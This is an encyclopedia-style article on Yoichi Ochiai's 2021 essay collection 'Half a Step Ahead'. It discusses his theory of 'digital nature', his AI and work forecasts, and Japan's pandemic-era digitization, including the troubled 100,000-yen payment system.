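# Yoichi Ochiai's essay collection "Half a Step Ahead" (2021)

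## The book, its author and its title

*Half a Step Ahead* (*半歩先を読む思考法*) is a collection of essays by Yoichi Ochiai, a Japanese media artist and computer scientist. Shinchosha, in Tokyo, published it in July 2021. The book has 253 pages and cost 1,400 yen, and the e-book is dated 19 July. There appears to be no English edition.

The title literally means "a way of thinking that reads half a step ahead". The phrase is less odd in Japanese than in English because the verb 読む, "to read", also means to anticipate, as when a go or shogi player reads the coming moves. The half step is deliberately modest. The usual expression is a full step ahead (一歩先), but common advice in Japanese business is to stay only half a step ahead, because customers will not follow anyone further in front. The subtitle, 落合陽一の見ている風景と考えていること, means "the scenery Yoichi Ochiai sees and what he is thinking about".

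That subtitle also appears to be the name of a magazine Ochiai writes on note, a Japanese publishing platform where he posts essays and diaries. If so, many of the essays probably began there as online posts, though the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, records no earlier place of publication. The library's catalogue summary describes the book as Ochiai's thinking in the middle of the pandemic, which puts most of the writing between early 2020 and the spring of 2021. NewsPicks, a business news service that has carried his discussion programme *Weekly Ochiai* since 2017, did not publish the book.

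Libraries classify Ochiai's book differently. The national library and Fukui's prefectural library put it at 304 in the Japanese decimal classification, the number for collected commentary on society. Seven other prefectural libraries, from Hokkaido to Aichi, shelve it at 914.6, among modern literary essays. Shinchosha marketed it as something closer to a manual, presenting the thought process a person needs to see a way forward through the turmoil. For the e-book, the publisher offered to reveal how a young talent whose days are scheduled by the minute manages to foresee the future.

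### Ochiai in 2021

Ochiai was thirty-three when the book came out. The catalogue summary describes him as a researcher, educator, media artist and business manager, and he held all of these jobs at once.

Ochiai took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015 with a thesis on making graphics from computed sound fields. That year he started a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, where he became an associate professor in 2017 and director of a research centre in 2020. The laboratory and the centre are both named after "digital nature", his term for a world in which people, things, living nature and computers are so connected that it can no longer be divided into "artificial" and "natural". Audible's author biography, *落合陽一*, describes two of his better-known experiments. Pixie Dust uses fields of ultrasound to hold and move small objects in the air, and Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds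 uses very short laser pulses to draw images in mid-air that a person can touch.

In its introduction for students, the laboratory, デジタルネイチャーグループ (2022), or Digital Nature Group, describes a wider programme than these demonstrations suggest. Its members build models of human characteristics so that they can use simulation to study the relation between people and machines as a problem of information and communication. Their work ranges from lasers and magnetic control to steering human behaviour, and their stated goal is an ecosystem in which people and computers live together. The University of Tsukuba's staff page for Ochiai, *落合 陽一(オチアイ ヨウイチ)*, lists, among other grants, 66.3 million yen for combining waves with digital fabrication. A much smaller grant of 6.24 million yen, which ended in March 2021, a few months before the book appeared, funded work on methods of making things that would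 get human and machine intelligence to cooperate creatively.

Ochiai also founded Pixie Dust Technologies in 2015 to sell products based on the control of waves. The company developed speakers that work through touch and materials with engineered acoustic properties. It later worked on the digital transformation of building sites (redesigning the work around software and data), and during the pandemic it offered businesses help with preventing infection.

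His career as an artist is older than either, going back to about 2010. In *Artist Statement*, Ochiai places his work between a material world that has mass and a world of data that has none, and calls media art a kind of local folk craft belonging to digital nature. Near the start of the statement, he names 風景 ("scenery"), which is half of the book's subtitle, as one of his themes. He continued to exhibit during the pandemic, with solo shows in Shibuya in the summer of 2020, Hong Kong in February 2021 and Kitakyushu that April and May.

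From 2019 he also sat on government advisory bodies, including the working group on Japan's digital reform legislation and the Visionary Council for the Moonshot programme, through which the Japanese state funds research towards goals mostly set for 2050. He therefore wrote about public administration with some inside knowledge, but also with a stake in the reforms and, through his company, in the market for digital services.

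Ochiai took on the newest of these roles in 2020, when he became one of the producers of signature pavilions for the 2025 world exposition in Osaka. On 2 March 2021, four months before the book was published, he gave an online lecture called "自然化するデジタル", roughly "The digital becoming natural", at the 夢洲新産業・都市創造機構's *第5回夢洲新産業・都市創造セミナー* (2021). The organisers promote new industry on Yumeshima, the artificial island where the exposition would be held. After the lecture, he joined a panel with an Osaka University economist and executives from the hygiene company Saraya and the trading house Itochu. Ochiai's *万博を終えて* (2026) is about the pavilion he built, null², which was mirrored inside and out. Visitors there talked with a three-dimensional double made from a scan of their own body. The pavilion's name combines the programming term for a value that does not exist with the Buddhist idea of emptiness.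 The pavilion closed on 13 October 2025.

### Dated essays and treatises

Ochiai had written more systematic books before this one. His Audible biography lists *The Century of Magic* (2015), *Digital Nature* (2018), *Japan Revitalization Strategy* (2018) and two later titles, but not *Half a Step Ahead*. It also omits *Work Style 5.0*, which Shogakukan published in June 2020, early in the pandemic, and which updates an older book of his to focus on what work people should do as AI advances. A selective list is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the essays are a companion to the books that set out his theory.

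A treatise has to define its terms and use them consistently, and a reader who rejects chapter two can reasonably reject whatever chapter five builds on it. A writer of short essays is free of these requirements and can discuss whatever happened that week, use a term defined in another book, and stop before the difficulties start. An objection that would defeat a chapter of a treatise may never come up in an essay.

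An essay written in April 2020 records what its writer expected before the outcome was known, so later readers can compare those expectations with what happened. Someone writing about that spring in 2023 knows how the emergency went and can hardly help tidying up their earlier guesses. I hesitate to call the earlier essay's advantage a real one, because it is so easy to lose.

 

An author assembling a collection in 2021 may leave out essays that aged badly. Essayists also rarely give deadlines or probabilities for their forecasts, so a claim that some pandemic habit "will remain" can seem right almost whatever happens.

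The Digital Nature Group (デジタルネイチャーグループ) warns new students that the direction of its work becomes clear only after several projects. Readers will probably also need to read several of the essays to see where they are heading.

### Reading half a step ahead

A statement attributed to Ochiai on a public notes page headed with his online handle, *ochyai*, resembles the book's title, though nothing ties it to the book. The advice is to think about today and tomorrow before the day after tomorrow, to keep the continuity between them if possible, and to "begin with the present and look ahead".

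In practice, an observer might start with something that already exists in a laboratory or among a few early users, and suppose that it becomes ordinary while most other things stay the same. The observer would then work out what people would do differently, and go no further until the present had changed.

Long-range forecasters, by contrast, pick a distant year and describe the world in it, either by extending trends or by reasoning through a chain of developments, each of which depends on the one before. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, a forecast with five links has about a one in three chance of being right (0.8⁵), and one with ten links has about a one in nine chance. Someone who predicts one link at a time, and looks again before predicting the next, does not need the whole chain to hold.

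Some distant things are easier to foresee than near ones. The number of seventy-year-olds in Japan in 2040 is a safer forecast than next year's most popular app, because nearly all of those people are already alive and the forecast doesn't depend on a long chain of events. A method that begins with the present also can't foresee sudden breaks. Anyone looking half a step ahead from the Japan of December 2019 would have missed the pandemic. The method works better after the shock, when the old long-range plans are out of date and the new present can be observed.

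Ochiai's short column *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From ubiquitous to digital nature"; Ochiai, 2017), written four years before the book and not included in it, shows how he moves from observation to expectation. It opened the February issue of the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. Ochiai observes that all sorts of objects were already being connected to the internet and that virtual versions of things were spreading. He reasons that if both trends continue, people will eventually be unable to tell whether what is in front of them is material or a virtual thing that does the same job. He adds that people were also becoming unable to tell a conversation with a program from one with a person. From these observations, he generalizes to a world where nobody can tell in what form any given thing expresses data.

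The expectation about conversation has held up well. Chatbots that could talk about almost anything reached the general public in late 2022, and within a few years people often could not tell them from humans in written conversation. The expectation about objects has held up less well, since hardly anyone mistakes an image of a table for a table. When Ochiai wanted visitors in 2025 to feel the boundary between the real and the virtual dissolve, he had to put up a mirrored building. The general claim goes well beyond the observations that lead up to it, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

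Ochiai also recalls in the column that he thought of the term "digital nature" when he arrived at Tsukuba and needed a name for his laboratory, and that his views firmed up later, as the projects went on. He therefore had an idea of where things were heading before he made most of the observations that now support it. This is normal for a researcher, but it weakens the idea that he predicts what comes next simply by looking at the present, because people tend to notice the steps that lead to a future they already expect.

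The statement on the notes page also addresses both the present and the future. It advises starting with today and, a few lines later, recommends a job that people will call valuable ten years from now.

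## Digital nature, the view of technology behind the essays

Ochiai worked out his general view of technology before he wrote the essays, in two books from the Tokyo publisher PLANETS, *The Century of Magic* (November 2015) and *Digital Nature* (June 2018). His most compact account of how he arrived at it is in *万博を終えて* ("After the Expo"), which he signed in December 2025. People looking back over ten years tend to remember their thinking as having developed more directly than it did, so that account needs checking against what he wrote at the time.

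### From floating particles to a new nature

Ochiai's account starts with his interest, around 2015, in holograms and augmented reality, which have no mass and look like images but can seem to have the presence of material things. Images and material things are normally easy to tell apart, since a picture of a cup needs a screen or a sheet of paper, and a hand can't close around it. His experiments made the difference less obvious. The dots of a Pixie Dust picture are solid particles, and the points of light in Fairy Lights in Femtoseconds need no screen and can be felt with a finger.

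Ochiai then asked whether nature is fixed or technology can change it. He came to think that the important thing was to connect the information inside a computer to the physical world outside. Researchers were already doing this with holograms that people could feel, machines that turn digital designs into objects, and devices that act on living bodies. As such techniques multiplied, he had the intuition that "nature is computation, and computation is nature". He concluded that computing and the physical world were merging, and that the mixture, digital nature, might be the core of a new civilization.

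His 2017 column, *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ*, supports much of this. He presents digital nature there as the stage after ubiquitous computing, the American computer scientist Mark Weiser's vision of computers spreading everywhere and working calmly in the background. Ochiai expected a more drastic change, in which data would go through "phase transitions", appearing as material at one moment and virtual the next, and a hybrid of human and machine would take the central place of human beings. He does not yet claim in the column that nature is computation.

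By 2018 Ochiai was closer to it. Yasuo Tanabe quotes *Digital Nature* at length in *AI、IoT時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* (2019), an article mainly about employment. In the quoted passages, Ochiai compares silicon chips with nerves, which also process signals, and points out that nerves inspired the artificial neural networks behind today's AI. He also imagines a projector that reproduces the light in a space as finely as a human eye can sample it, so that someone standing there could not tell by sight which things were really present.

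The experiments show that a computer can steer matter if it calculates the right forces. They do not support the much stronger claim, which the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse put forward in the 1960s, that natural processes are themselves computations, because sound would push a floating bead the same way whether or not Zuse was right.

Ochiai also calls digital nature an unavoidable future, but this doesn't follow even if he is right that nature is computation. Nature would have been computation in 1750 too, and that didn't force anyone to build a computer. What people build depends on what it costs, who will pay and what the law allows. Supersonic passenger flight, for example, worked, but airlines gave it up in 2003.

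Tanabe's doubt was more down-to-earth: he found it strange to think of inorganic machines as taking part in an ecosystem. He noted that doctors already work routinely with CT and MRI scanners without feeling the need to call this a fusion of machine and nature. One could go further and say that the boundary between machine and nature may matter more as it gets harder to see. A forged banknote is still forged even if no shopkeeper can detect it, and as forgeries improve, everyone has a greater need for some other way to tell them from real money.

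### Magic and understanding

The title of *The Century of Magic* plays on "century of images", Ochiai's name for the twentieth century, chosen because mass media dominated it. In the present century computers are everywhere and have turned most things into black boxes, which he treats as a kind of magic. In his 2026 account he compares people who use smartphones and large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, with the first humans to use fire, who enjoyed its effects without knowing the causes. Technology is now, in his word, re-enchanting a world from which science seemed to have driven out magic.

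The word reverses a famous phrase of the sociologist Max Weber, who spoke in 1917 of the disenchantment of the world. Weber said that a tram passenger usually has no idea what makes the tram move, but still lives in a disenchanted world because the passenger believes anyone who wanted to could find out. By that standard, a smartphone is no more magical than a tram. Language models suit Ochiai's argument better, since even the engineers who train them can't fully explain why a model gives one answer and not another.

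Ochiai gives a second, rather different explanation of magic in the same account. He writes that the essence of magic is 即今 ("this very moment"), the power to compress time, space and knowledge and make them available at once. A phone does this with the world's information, and a language model does it with expert knowledge. But how fast a technology works is separate from whether people understand it. A network engineer who understands every step of a search gets the results as fast as anyone else, and a slow machine can be completely baffling. The lack of understanding has more serious consequences than the speed, because people who can't check a system have to trust whoever runs it.

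### Buddhism and folk craft

Ochiai thinks that East Asian ideas fit a world without a line between natural and artificial. In *万博を終えて* he draws on Kegon, a school of Buddhism that came to Japan from China. Kegon teaches that the universal principle and particular things do not obstruct each other (理事無碍), and that particular things do not obstruct one another either, so that each contains and reflects the rest (事事無碍). The school traditionally pictures this as a net with a jewel at every knot, each jewel reflecting all the others. Ochiai sees the same structure in a network of directly connected devices, each holding a compressed intelligence and even a sense of ethics.

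His other source is *mingei*, or folk craft, the movement in which Yanagi Muneyoshi and others championed the plain bowls and cloth that unnamed craftspeople made for daily use. Ochiai expects a "techno-mingei", in which the line between makers and users fades, as the line between composers and DJs already has. He also speaks of "digital fermentation". Some of this is closer to poetry than to argument, as when he describes a world where apples talk about gravity and furniture whispers philosophy.

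Ochiai insists that the Buddhist reading follows necessarily from digital nature and is not a matter of personal taste. His conversation with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, is a reason to doubt that. In the transcript published by archive.tw (2026), Tang describes a very similar web of relationships in terms of Daoism and care ethics, a branch of feminist philosophy. Ochiai himself distinguishes the Chinese idea of nature, structured by yin and yang, from the looser Japanese one. If several traditions fit digital nature about equally well, it doesn't require any particular one.

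The jewels in the net are also equals, which computers on a network usually aren't. A phone depends on a distant data centre far more than the data centre depends on any one phone. Ochiai partly answers this by running AI models on his own Mac, and he says the models need 60 to 100 watts. The comparison would fit better if more people did the same.

### Work under AI

Much of *Digital Nature* is about work, and Tanabe reports this part closely. Ochiai promises to combine the diversity of premodern life with modern efficiency. He argues that modern schools trained people into a standard shape, like boxes, because boxes stack, but that computers able to calculate the differences between individuals could stack apples and bananas as well. He adds that office work now exhausts the brain more than the body, so people will have to manage their stress instead of their time.

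He then divides the coming society into two ways of life, "AI+BI" and "AI+VC". He expects many countries to adopt a basic income (cash that the state pays to everyone, enough for a minimum standard of living) or something close to it as AI raises production. People in the "AI+BI" group do short, simple work under instructions from machines. Those in the "AI+VC" group, named after venture capital, take risks outside the existing system and use machines to create the next innovation.

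Tanabe admired the book but thought this contrast too simple. He worried that Ochiai had not directly addressed inequality or the problems of old age, and he hoped for a more detailed analysis. His worry is reasonable, since a nurse's work is neither simple nor like a start-up, and a retired person with a weak heart may need much more than a minimum income. It is also odd that a world Ochiai recommends for its diversity would contain only two kinds of people. The two would have very unequal power, because entrepreneurs would presumably build many of the machines that give everyone else instructions. Ochiai does not appear to have published a reply.

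Tanabe thought the forecasts of job losses disagreed too much to be useful. An Oxford study had found 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, while a later analysis, which counted a job as lost only if machines could do every task in it, found 9 per cent. Tanabe expected the content of most jobs to change whatever happened to their number. He cited a Mitsubishi Research Institute forecast that by 2030 Japan would have too many clerical and production workers and 1.7 million too few specialists. He recommended more practical vocational education, better use of retired employees, and early retraining for people already in work, with financial help and some job protection.

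Tanabe agreed with Ochiai about the fear of AI. Ochiai had argued in 2018 that AI engineers, not AI itself, would take specialists' jobs as computer scientists moved into one field after another. That prediction has aged badly, as his own later remarks show. In a March 2026 conversation with Tang, he said that AI agents write code and papers faster than people can review them and that "humans are becoming the bottleneck". Engineers are now in the same position as everyone else. He also expected automated scientific research to begin in 2026 or 2027.

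In the same conversation he returned to inequality. He cited the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the return on capital tends to exceed economic growth, and wondered whether this still matters so much when everyone can use the same powerful AI. For 300 dollars, he said, he could build almost anything that exists on a screen. He suggested that sharing open-source software is a form of redistribution, rather like a basic income. Cheap tools help people who have something to build, but they don't give anyone a share in the companies that own the data centres, and Piketty's argument is about ownership. Tang agreed that there was no difference in access, but added "for now".

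### What changed after 2021

Ochiai kept the main idea and most of its vocabulary. Digital Nature Group's *Exihibit List* (2022) lists the laser images under the heading "between image and matter" and has another heading for the folk craft of a new nature. In *SINIC理論とデジタルネイチャー* (2024), he related digital nature to SINIC theory, a long-range forecasting scheme that the founder of the electronics company Omron presented in 1970. That May, in the diary entry *GW日記4日目* (2024), he described a loop in which symbols take physical form and physical things suggest new symbols.

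In 2017 Ochiai expected that nobody would be able to tell the material from the virtual. In his text for the 2026 video work *Liquid Universe*, he makes a more careful claim that is easier to defend, that image and matter change places and flow into each other but "keep their distinction".

The largest test of the idea was null², his pavilion at the 2025 Osaka exposition. In *null²*, Ochiai (2025) contrasts the pavilion with the Tower of the Sun, the fixed monument that Tarō Okamoto built for the 1970 exposition in nearby Suita. Robotic arms and low-frequency speakers pushed and shook the pavilion's mirrored skin to keep the reflected landscape moving. Visitors could use a phone app beforehand to clone their voices for their digital doubles. At each session in the mirrored theatre, the system picked three people at random and showed their doubles on a tall screen. A language model drew their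 tastes and traits from the conversation and turned them into images and sound.

Ochiai connects this with the Buddhist teaching of emptiness, which denies that anyone has a fixed self. The app seems to conflict with that teaching, because it builds a lasting profile of the user and is meant to produce a faithful copy of them. It is also unknown whether the experience loosened visitors' sense of self. Ochiai says the paper contains no quantitative evaluation of their experience and no data on their behaviour, and he leaves both to later research.

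The book *Matagi Drive* (2026) is named after the *matagi*, hunters of Japan's snowy north. Its subtitle describes a theory of civilization beyond human intelligence, "at the edges of digital nature". Ochiai explains in *万博を終えて* that matagi belong to a farming society but use their own language and follow their own beliefs in the winter mountains. He says he approaches the new digital culture in the same spirit, as a hunter-gatherer in a forest. People seem to have less control in this picture than in the one from 2018, in which the entrepreneur used machines to make the next innovation, because the hunter lives on what the forest happens to offer.

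His first novel, *Everything Is Made of Computation*, followed in September 2026 and treats human beings as computing devices with brains and bodies. Ochiai told Real Sound in *1文字も書いていない？* (2026) that he had not written a single character of it. A language model wrote the book after further training on about 350 million characters of his own text, and he did not let himself correct a word. His books and some 250 research papers were not enough to make the model sound like him, but it improved sharply once he added private messages, old diaries and transcripts of his speech. The experiment shows that a machine can imitate a writer convincingly, at least to that writer's satisfaction, if it has enough records of the writer's life, but it can't establish whether human beings are computing devices.

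### Control of the systems

Ochiai says little about AI risk as such, and his clearest statement about control is an analogy with brewing. He told Tang that people who make sake or cheese "control the environment itself" but cannot control each microbe, and he thinks living with AI agents will be similar. He adds that humans alone should not design that environment. He is uneasy that, as he describes it, engineers have spent five years putting humans inside AI loops.

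The comparison is good up to a point. Nobody can supervise millions of agents one at a time, so the rules and limits around them matter a great deal. But a brewer can taste the sake and pour away a bad batch, and Ochiai doesn't say who would have that power over AI agents. Tang's answer is that communities should keep their own small models and correct them. Tang also describes a legal remedy from Taiwan, where a platform that fails to take down a fraudulent advertisement after a warning shares liability for the victims' losses.

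In archive.tw's transcript, Ochiai suggests that objects can embody ethics. He takes this idea from Yanagi, who saw an ethic in everyday ceramics, and hopes that connected devices will embody one too. But the maker of a connected device, unlike a potter, can change how it behaves years after the sale, so the owner also needs some say over the maker.

Ochiai comes closest to discussing governance in the null² paper. The app uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to protect visitors' data, and he says that this prevents misuse and accords with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A blockchain can make tampering evident, but it can't stop someone with legitimate access from misusing a cloned voice, and the app also lets people talk with other visitors' doubles. Ochiai does not explain in the paper how visitors consented to this or how they could have a double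 deleted. In the paper and in *万博を終えて*, he does not discuss AI systems that escape human control, or say who should inspect them and who could order them shut down.

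## Remote life and the digitization of Japanese institutions

Japan declared a state of emergency on 7 April 2020, first for seven prefectures and soon for the whole country. Companies, schools and clinics that had put off working online for years started within weeks, as the banker Kazuhiro Higashi writes in his introduction to *変容する暮らしと働き方* (2020), a set of interviews from the research institute NIRA.

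Public offices had further to go, since many official procedures still required a paper form, an in-person visit or a personal seal (*hanko*). In a reform plan that July, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) told every ministry to review all such requirements by the end of the year. Taro Kono, who became minister for administrative reform in September, campaigned first against seals and then against fax machines. The Japan Times (2020) reported that he expected getting rid of seals to help get rid of faxes, since people often faxed a document because it needed a stamp.

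### What a screen leaves out

Mass (質量), which images and data lack, was already one of Ochiai's themes before the pandemic. The title of his 2019 photography exhibition in Tokyo, 質量への憧憬, means roughly "longing for mass". The longing is slightly odd, because he expects the digital and the physical to merge.

In the first year of the pandemic, Ochiai (2020) published an unsigned text on his website as the concept for the exhibition *The New Japan Islands 2020*. It starts with a person deep in the mountains who feels the spray of a waterfall and senses something beyond human understanding. According to the text, this feeling comes from inside the body as it takes in the texture and mass of things at extremely high resolution. The text says that people who are always connected to digital information also live in a kind of nature, where images arrive in a muddy torrent that nobody controls. It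 leaves open what sort of intuition this might produce, and suggests looking for it in internet memes.

If the difference between a waterfall and a video of one is a matter of resolution, the longing makes sense, because a screen will give the body much less than the world does until the merger happens. It is unclear how far the essays in *Half a Step Ahead* make the same argument.

Resolution can't be the only difference between a video call and an office, though. Yoshihisa Aono, president of the software company Cybozu, told NIRA that remote workers had gained time with their families and been spared long meetings, but had lost the "noise-like information" they used to get from seeing and hearing colleagues. A sharper picture would not bring that back, because a video call carries only what someone has decided to send. In an office, people also overhear the argument two desks away and see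 the look on a manager's face after a phone call.

Ochiai continued to make physical works. One print from 2020 has the English title *Archiving audio-visual instruments in material representation I*, and its one-line note is about sealing away industrial society while thinking about vaporwave, a style of music and imagery that recycles old commercial culture. From 2020 to 2025 he also held exhibitions in an Edo-period merchant's house in the mountain town of Takayama. In *記憶の駕籠,時空を編む ∽ 日下部民藝館 2020–2025*, Ochiai (2025) describes the house as a place for experiments in dissolving the border between matter and information. He brought AI, electronic music, platinum prints and Shinto ritual into it.

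### A concert in two versions

His concert with the Japan Philharmonic Orchestra on 13 October 2020 dealt with remote presence more directly, since most of the audience was not in the hall. The project had begun in 2018 and had already explored what happens to music when part of it is missing. Ochiai (2020), in *Ars Electronica 2020*, describes an earlier concert where people with and without hearing impairments listened together and the performance moved between sound and sight.

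The pandemic had forced the orchestra to scrap its original plan. In Japanese, a scrapped plan "becomes blank paper", so the organisers put a blank in the title, "____ Orchestra", according to the Japanese page for *双生する音楽会* (2020). Audiences were meant to think about what word belonged there. Just before the performance ended, the organisers revealed their answer, 双生, "born as twins". The English title became *Un-Synchronized Orchestra*.

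A limited audience sat in the Tokyo Metropolitan Theatre, surrounded by the music and watching images from an 8K projector. People at home got a 2K picture, with about a sixteenth as many pixels, and sound at 384 kilobits per second, roughly a quarter of the data rate of a CD. For the online version only, the design studio WOW added computer graphics to the camera picture so that shapes seemed to share the stage with the musicians. WOW's *Un-Synchronized Orchestra* (2020) explains that the studio built the visual side around this version. The images in the hall sometimes matched it, sometimes answered it and sometimes clashed with it. People who had been in the hall could watch the online version later and compare the two.

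Ochiai and WOW therefore treated the stream as a second work made from the same performance, not as a poor copy of the concert. WOW regards neither as superior, but that was the designers' aim, and there appears to be no survey of what either audience thought. The solution also suits art better than most other things people had to do remotely in 2020, because a teacher, for example, would have to prepare two lessons.

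### The 100,000-yen payment

According to the Cabinet Office, the government had cut the cost of official procedures by 25.5 per cent by March 2020, exceeding its target of 20 per cent. A month later it decided to pay everyone in the country 100,000 yen. The Ministry of Internal Affairs (総務省) budgeted 12.73 trillion yen for the payments and another 146 billion yen for administration. Municipalities had to administer the payments, and the head of each household had to apply for all its members, by post or online.

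Masanori Kusunoki, a government IT adviser who had helped build the online system, explained that summer what had gone wrong. He had some reason to defend the system, but he is frank about its faults in *特別定額給付金* (Kusunoki, 2020). The cabinet approved the payment on 20 April, the government signed a contract with the developer the same day, and the online form opened in the early hours of 1 May.

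Suppose that a Ms Watanabe applied that morning. She needed a My Number card, an identity card with a chip, tied to the twelve-digit number that the state gives each resident. Only about one resident in six had the card. The other requirements, listed in TechWave (2020), were two PINs, a computer, a card reader or a suitable phone, and proof of her bank account, preferably already photographed. She then typed in her name, address, family members' names and account details, and pressed send.

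Ms Watanabe's city downloaded her application and, as many cities did, printed it. According to a briefing paper from Wakayama prefecture, this was because the application site, the resident register and the city's accounting system were not connected. An official checked the printout against the register by eye, then typed her account number into the accounting system.

Apart from the bank account, the city already had nearly everything she had typed. If she had applied by post, her form would have arrived with the family's details printed on it. The online form had no access to the register, so she had to type them herself and could make mistakes that the paper form would have prevented.

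A computer could have matched her to the register at once by her My Number, but officials may use that number only for tasks listed in law, and Parliament had passed a budget for the payment without adding it to the list. That left only her name, address, date of birth and sex to match her by. Watanabe can be written 渡辺, 渡邊 or 渡邉, and a simple program treats these as three different names. Municipalities had also created their own versions of rare characters, more than a million in total. Her bank identified her by the phonetic spelling of her name, which the resident register did not contain and which no program can reliably work out from the characters.

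A serial number on the card's chip could have offered a way around this, but the online form failed to record it properly for the first few days, and some municipal systems could not search by it.

The form also let people apply as often as they liked. Kusunoki says this was deliberate, because applicants might need to correct an error or add people if the household had more than ten members. The designers also tried to avoid building a central store of applications. Japan's Supreme Court had accepted the national network of resident records partly because no single body could manage everyone's information through it. In Wakayama, people submitted the form again because the confirmation emails were slow to arrive.

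The obstacles were in the law, the registers and the way officials handled applications after they arrived, so a better-looking form would have solved almost none of this. Kusunoki adds that public bodies usually copied the paper form's boxes onto the screen so that staff could print online applications and handle them like paper ones.

The online form did not cause most of the delay, however. Only about two million applications came through it, in a country with some 58 million households. The Tokyo ward of Nakano received 12,102 applications online and 213,226 by post, including repeats. In Chiba, about 300,000 forms arrived almost as soon as postal applications opened. According to Chiba's own review (2020), opening the envelopes took so many staff that the city checked 20,000 applications a week instead of the planned 80,000. It later reached 120,000 a week by extending working hours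 and adding staff and computers.

It is not known whether Ochiai discussed the payment in his essays.

### Law or willpower

It is also unclear how much Ochiai says in the essays about public offices in general. His seat on the digital reform working group doesn't settle this, since the group's conclusions can't simply be credited to one member. Others who wrote about the problem in 2020 disagreed about what was blocking change.

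Aono, whose company sells office software, thought it was a matter of will. He said the payment had clearly divided municipalities that had adopted IT from those that hadn't, and that adopting it took neither a lot of money nor great expertise. Kusunoki put more weight on the law and on the division of labour, in which the national government makes the rules and each of 1,741 municipalities works out its own procedure and runs its own system.

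The results partly support Aono. Neyagawa, a city in Osaka prefecture, had paid about 90 per cent of households by early June, while the city of Osaka had paid only 12 per cent of its applications by the end of that month. But Osaka had 1.52 million households, and Neyagawa's review (2020) reports that the city paid some people twice and others too little. Will and good management can explain why one city was faster than another, but they could not make it legal for any city to use My Number.

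Kusunoki proposed asking applicants only for an identifier, confirmation that they wanted the money, and a bank account. Ideally, municipalities would already hold the account details. He warned against the popular idea of having banks collect their customers' My Numbers, because municipalities would still not know which accounts to pay and payments would be no faster. He also wanted the government to design the rules, procedure and software together from the start, which is close to what digital transformation means.

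Four members of the government's economic council, including the businessmen Hiroaki Nakanishi and Takeshi Niinami, made a broader proposal in *デジタル化の加速により利便性の高いサービスと新産業の創出を* (2020). They wanted standard cloud systems for national and local government, and services that require people to submit the same information only once. They also predicted that digitization would overcome distance and speed up migration from the cities to the regions. Aono was less sure, but thought such a return might be starting.

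### The later record

In a June 2020 survey that NIRA reprinted, 61 per cent of people in the three big urban regions who had tried telework agreed that it would let them live in a distant place they liked, as did 47 per cent of those who hadn't tried it. Few of them seem to have moved. The Tokyo region's gain from the rest of Japan fell from about 149,000 people in 2019 to 82,000 in 2021, but recovered to 136,000 in 2024.

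Telework lasted better. In the land ministry's annual survey, teleworkers made up about 15 per cent of employees in the 2019 financial year, 27 per cent in 2021 and still nearly 25 per cent in 2024, according to results from March 2025. Most employees did not experience the "major revolution in the way we work" that the publisher's blurb for Ochiai's *Work Style 5.0* attributed to the virus. Still, an increase of two-thirds that outlasted the emergency is large by the standards of Japanese offices.

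The seals were phased out faster than many people expected. In November 2020 Kono announced that the government would drop them from all but 83 of about 15,000 procedures. Fax machines were harder to eliminate. Ryall reports in *Japan’s Taro Kono wants to stamp out the fax machine* that Kono was still urging companies to give them up when he ran the Digital Agency, which the government had founded in September 2021.

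Several of Kusunoki's remedies also slowly came about. A 2021 law let people register a bank account for public payments and let the government designate benefits for which municipalities could use My Number. Since May 2025, family registers have recorded how names are pronounced. Municipalities had until March 2026 to move their main systems to common standards, but by mid-2025 about a tenth of the systems were expected to miss it.

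The closest later parallel to the 2020 payment is a service that the government opened to municipalities in February 2024. Residents prove their identity with a My Number card and apply online, and the money arrives within days. The Cabinet Secretariat, writing nearly four years after the emergency, contrasts this with the usual method, in which staff mail out forms, sort the replies, correct errors and take a list of transfers to the bank on a minidisc or something similar.

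Paper also remained part of the new service. The Digital Agency's manual (2024) for municipalities went from version 1.00 to 1.08 in four months, and early revisions added instructions for paper applications and for transfers made outside the system.

### Errors, privacy and people without cards

Matching people by number solves the Watanabe problem but creates another. If an official attaches the wrong number to a record, every connected system will repeat the mistake. The government acknowledged in its *マイナンバー制度及びマイナンバーカードに関する政策パッケージ* (2023) that several public schemes had linked records to the wrong person's number, so that people looking up their own information might see a stranger's. It promised to check every scheme whose data people could view online. The check found errors in roughly one record in 10,000, which is a low rate, but a single error can let a stranger read someone's medical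 records.

The errors strengthen the case for keeping databases separate, which the Supreme Court's reasoning had encouraged. Separation limits what a single office or thief can find out, but it also caused some of the tedious checking in 2020. Kusunoki's short form is a partial solution. It reduces the information an office could lose by asking for less of it, but the office must still be able to look up the rest.

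Card ownership had risen to about four in five residents by 2025, leaving some 25 million people without one. When the government stopped issuing ordinary health insurance cards in December 2024, it had to provide a separate certificate for them. The paper route in the benefits service also serves people without a card.

But paper applications exclude people too. In July 2020 Nakano sent reminders to 16,917 people who had not applied for their 100,000 yen. Its staff helped residents fill in the form, and telephoned or visited some of them at home. The ward was also considering a separate application period for people who had missed the deadline because they were living in care facilities. A municipality that already had residents' account details and consent could have paid them without a form.
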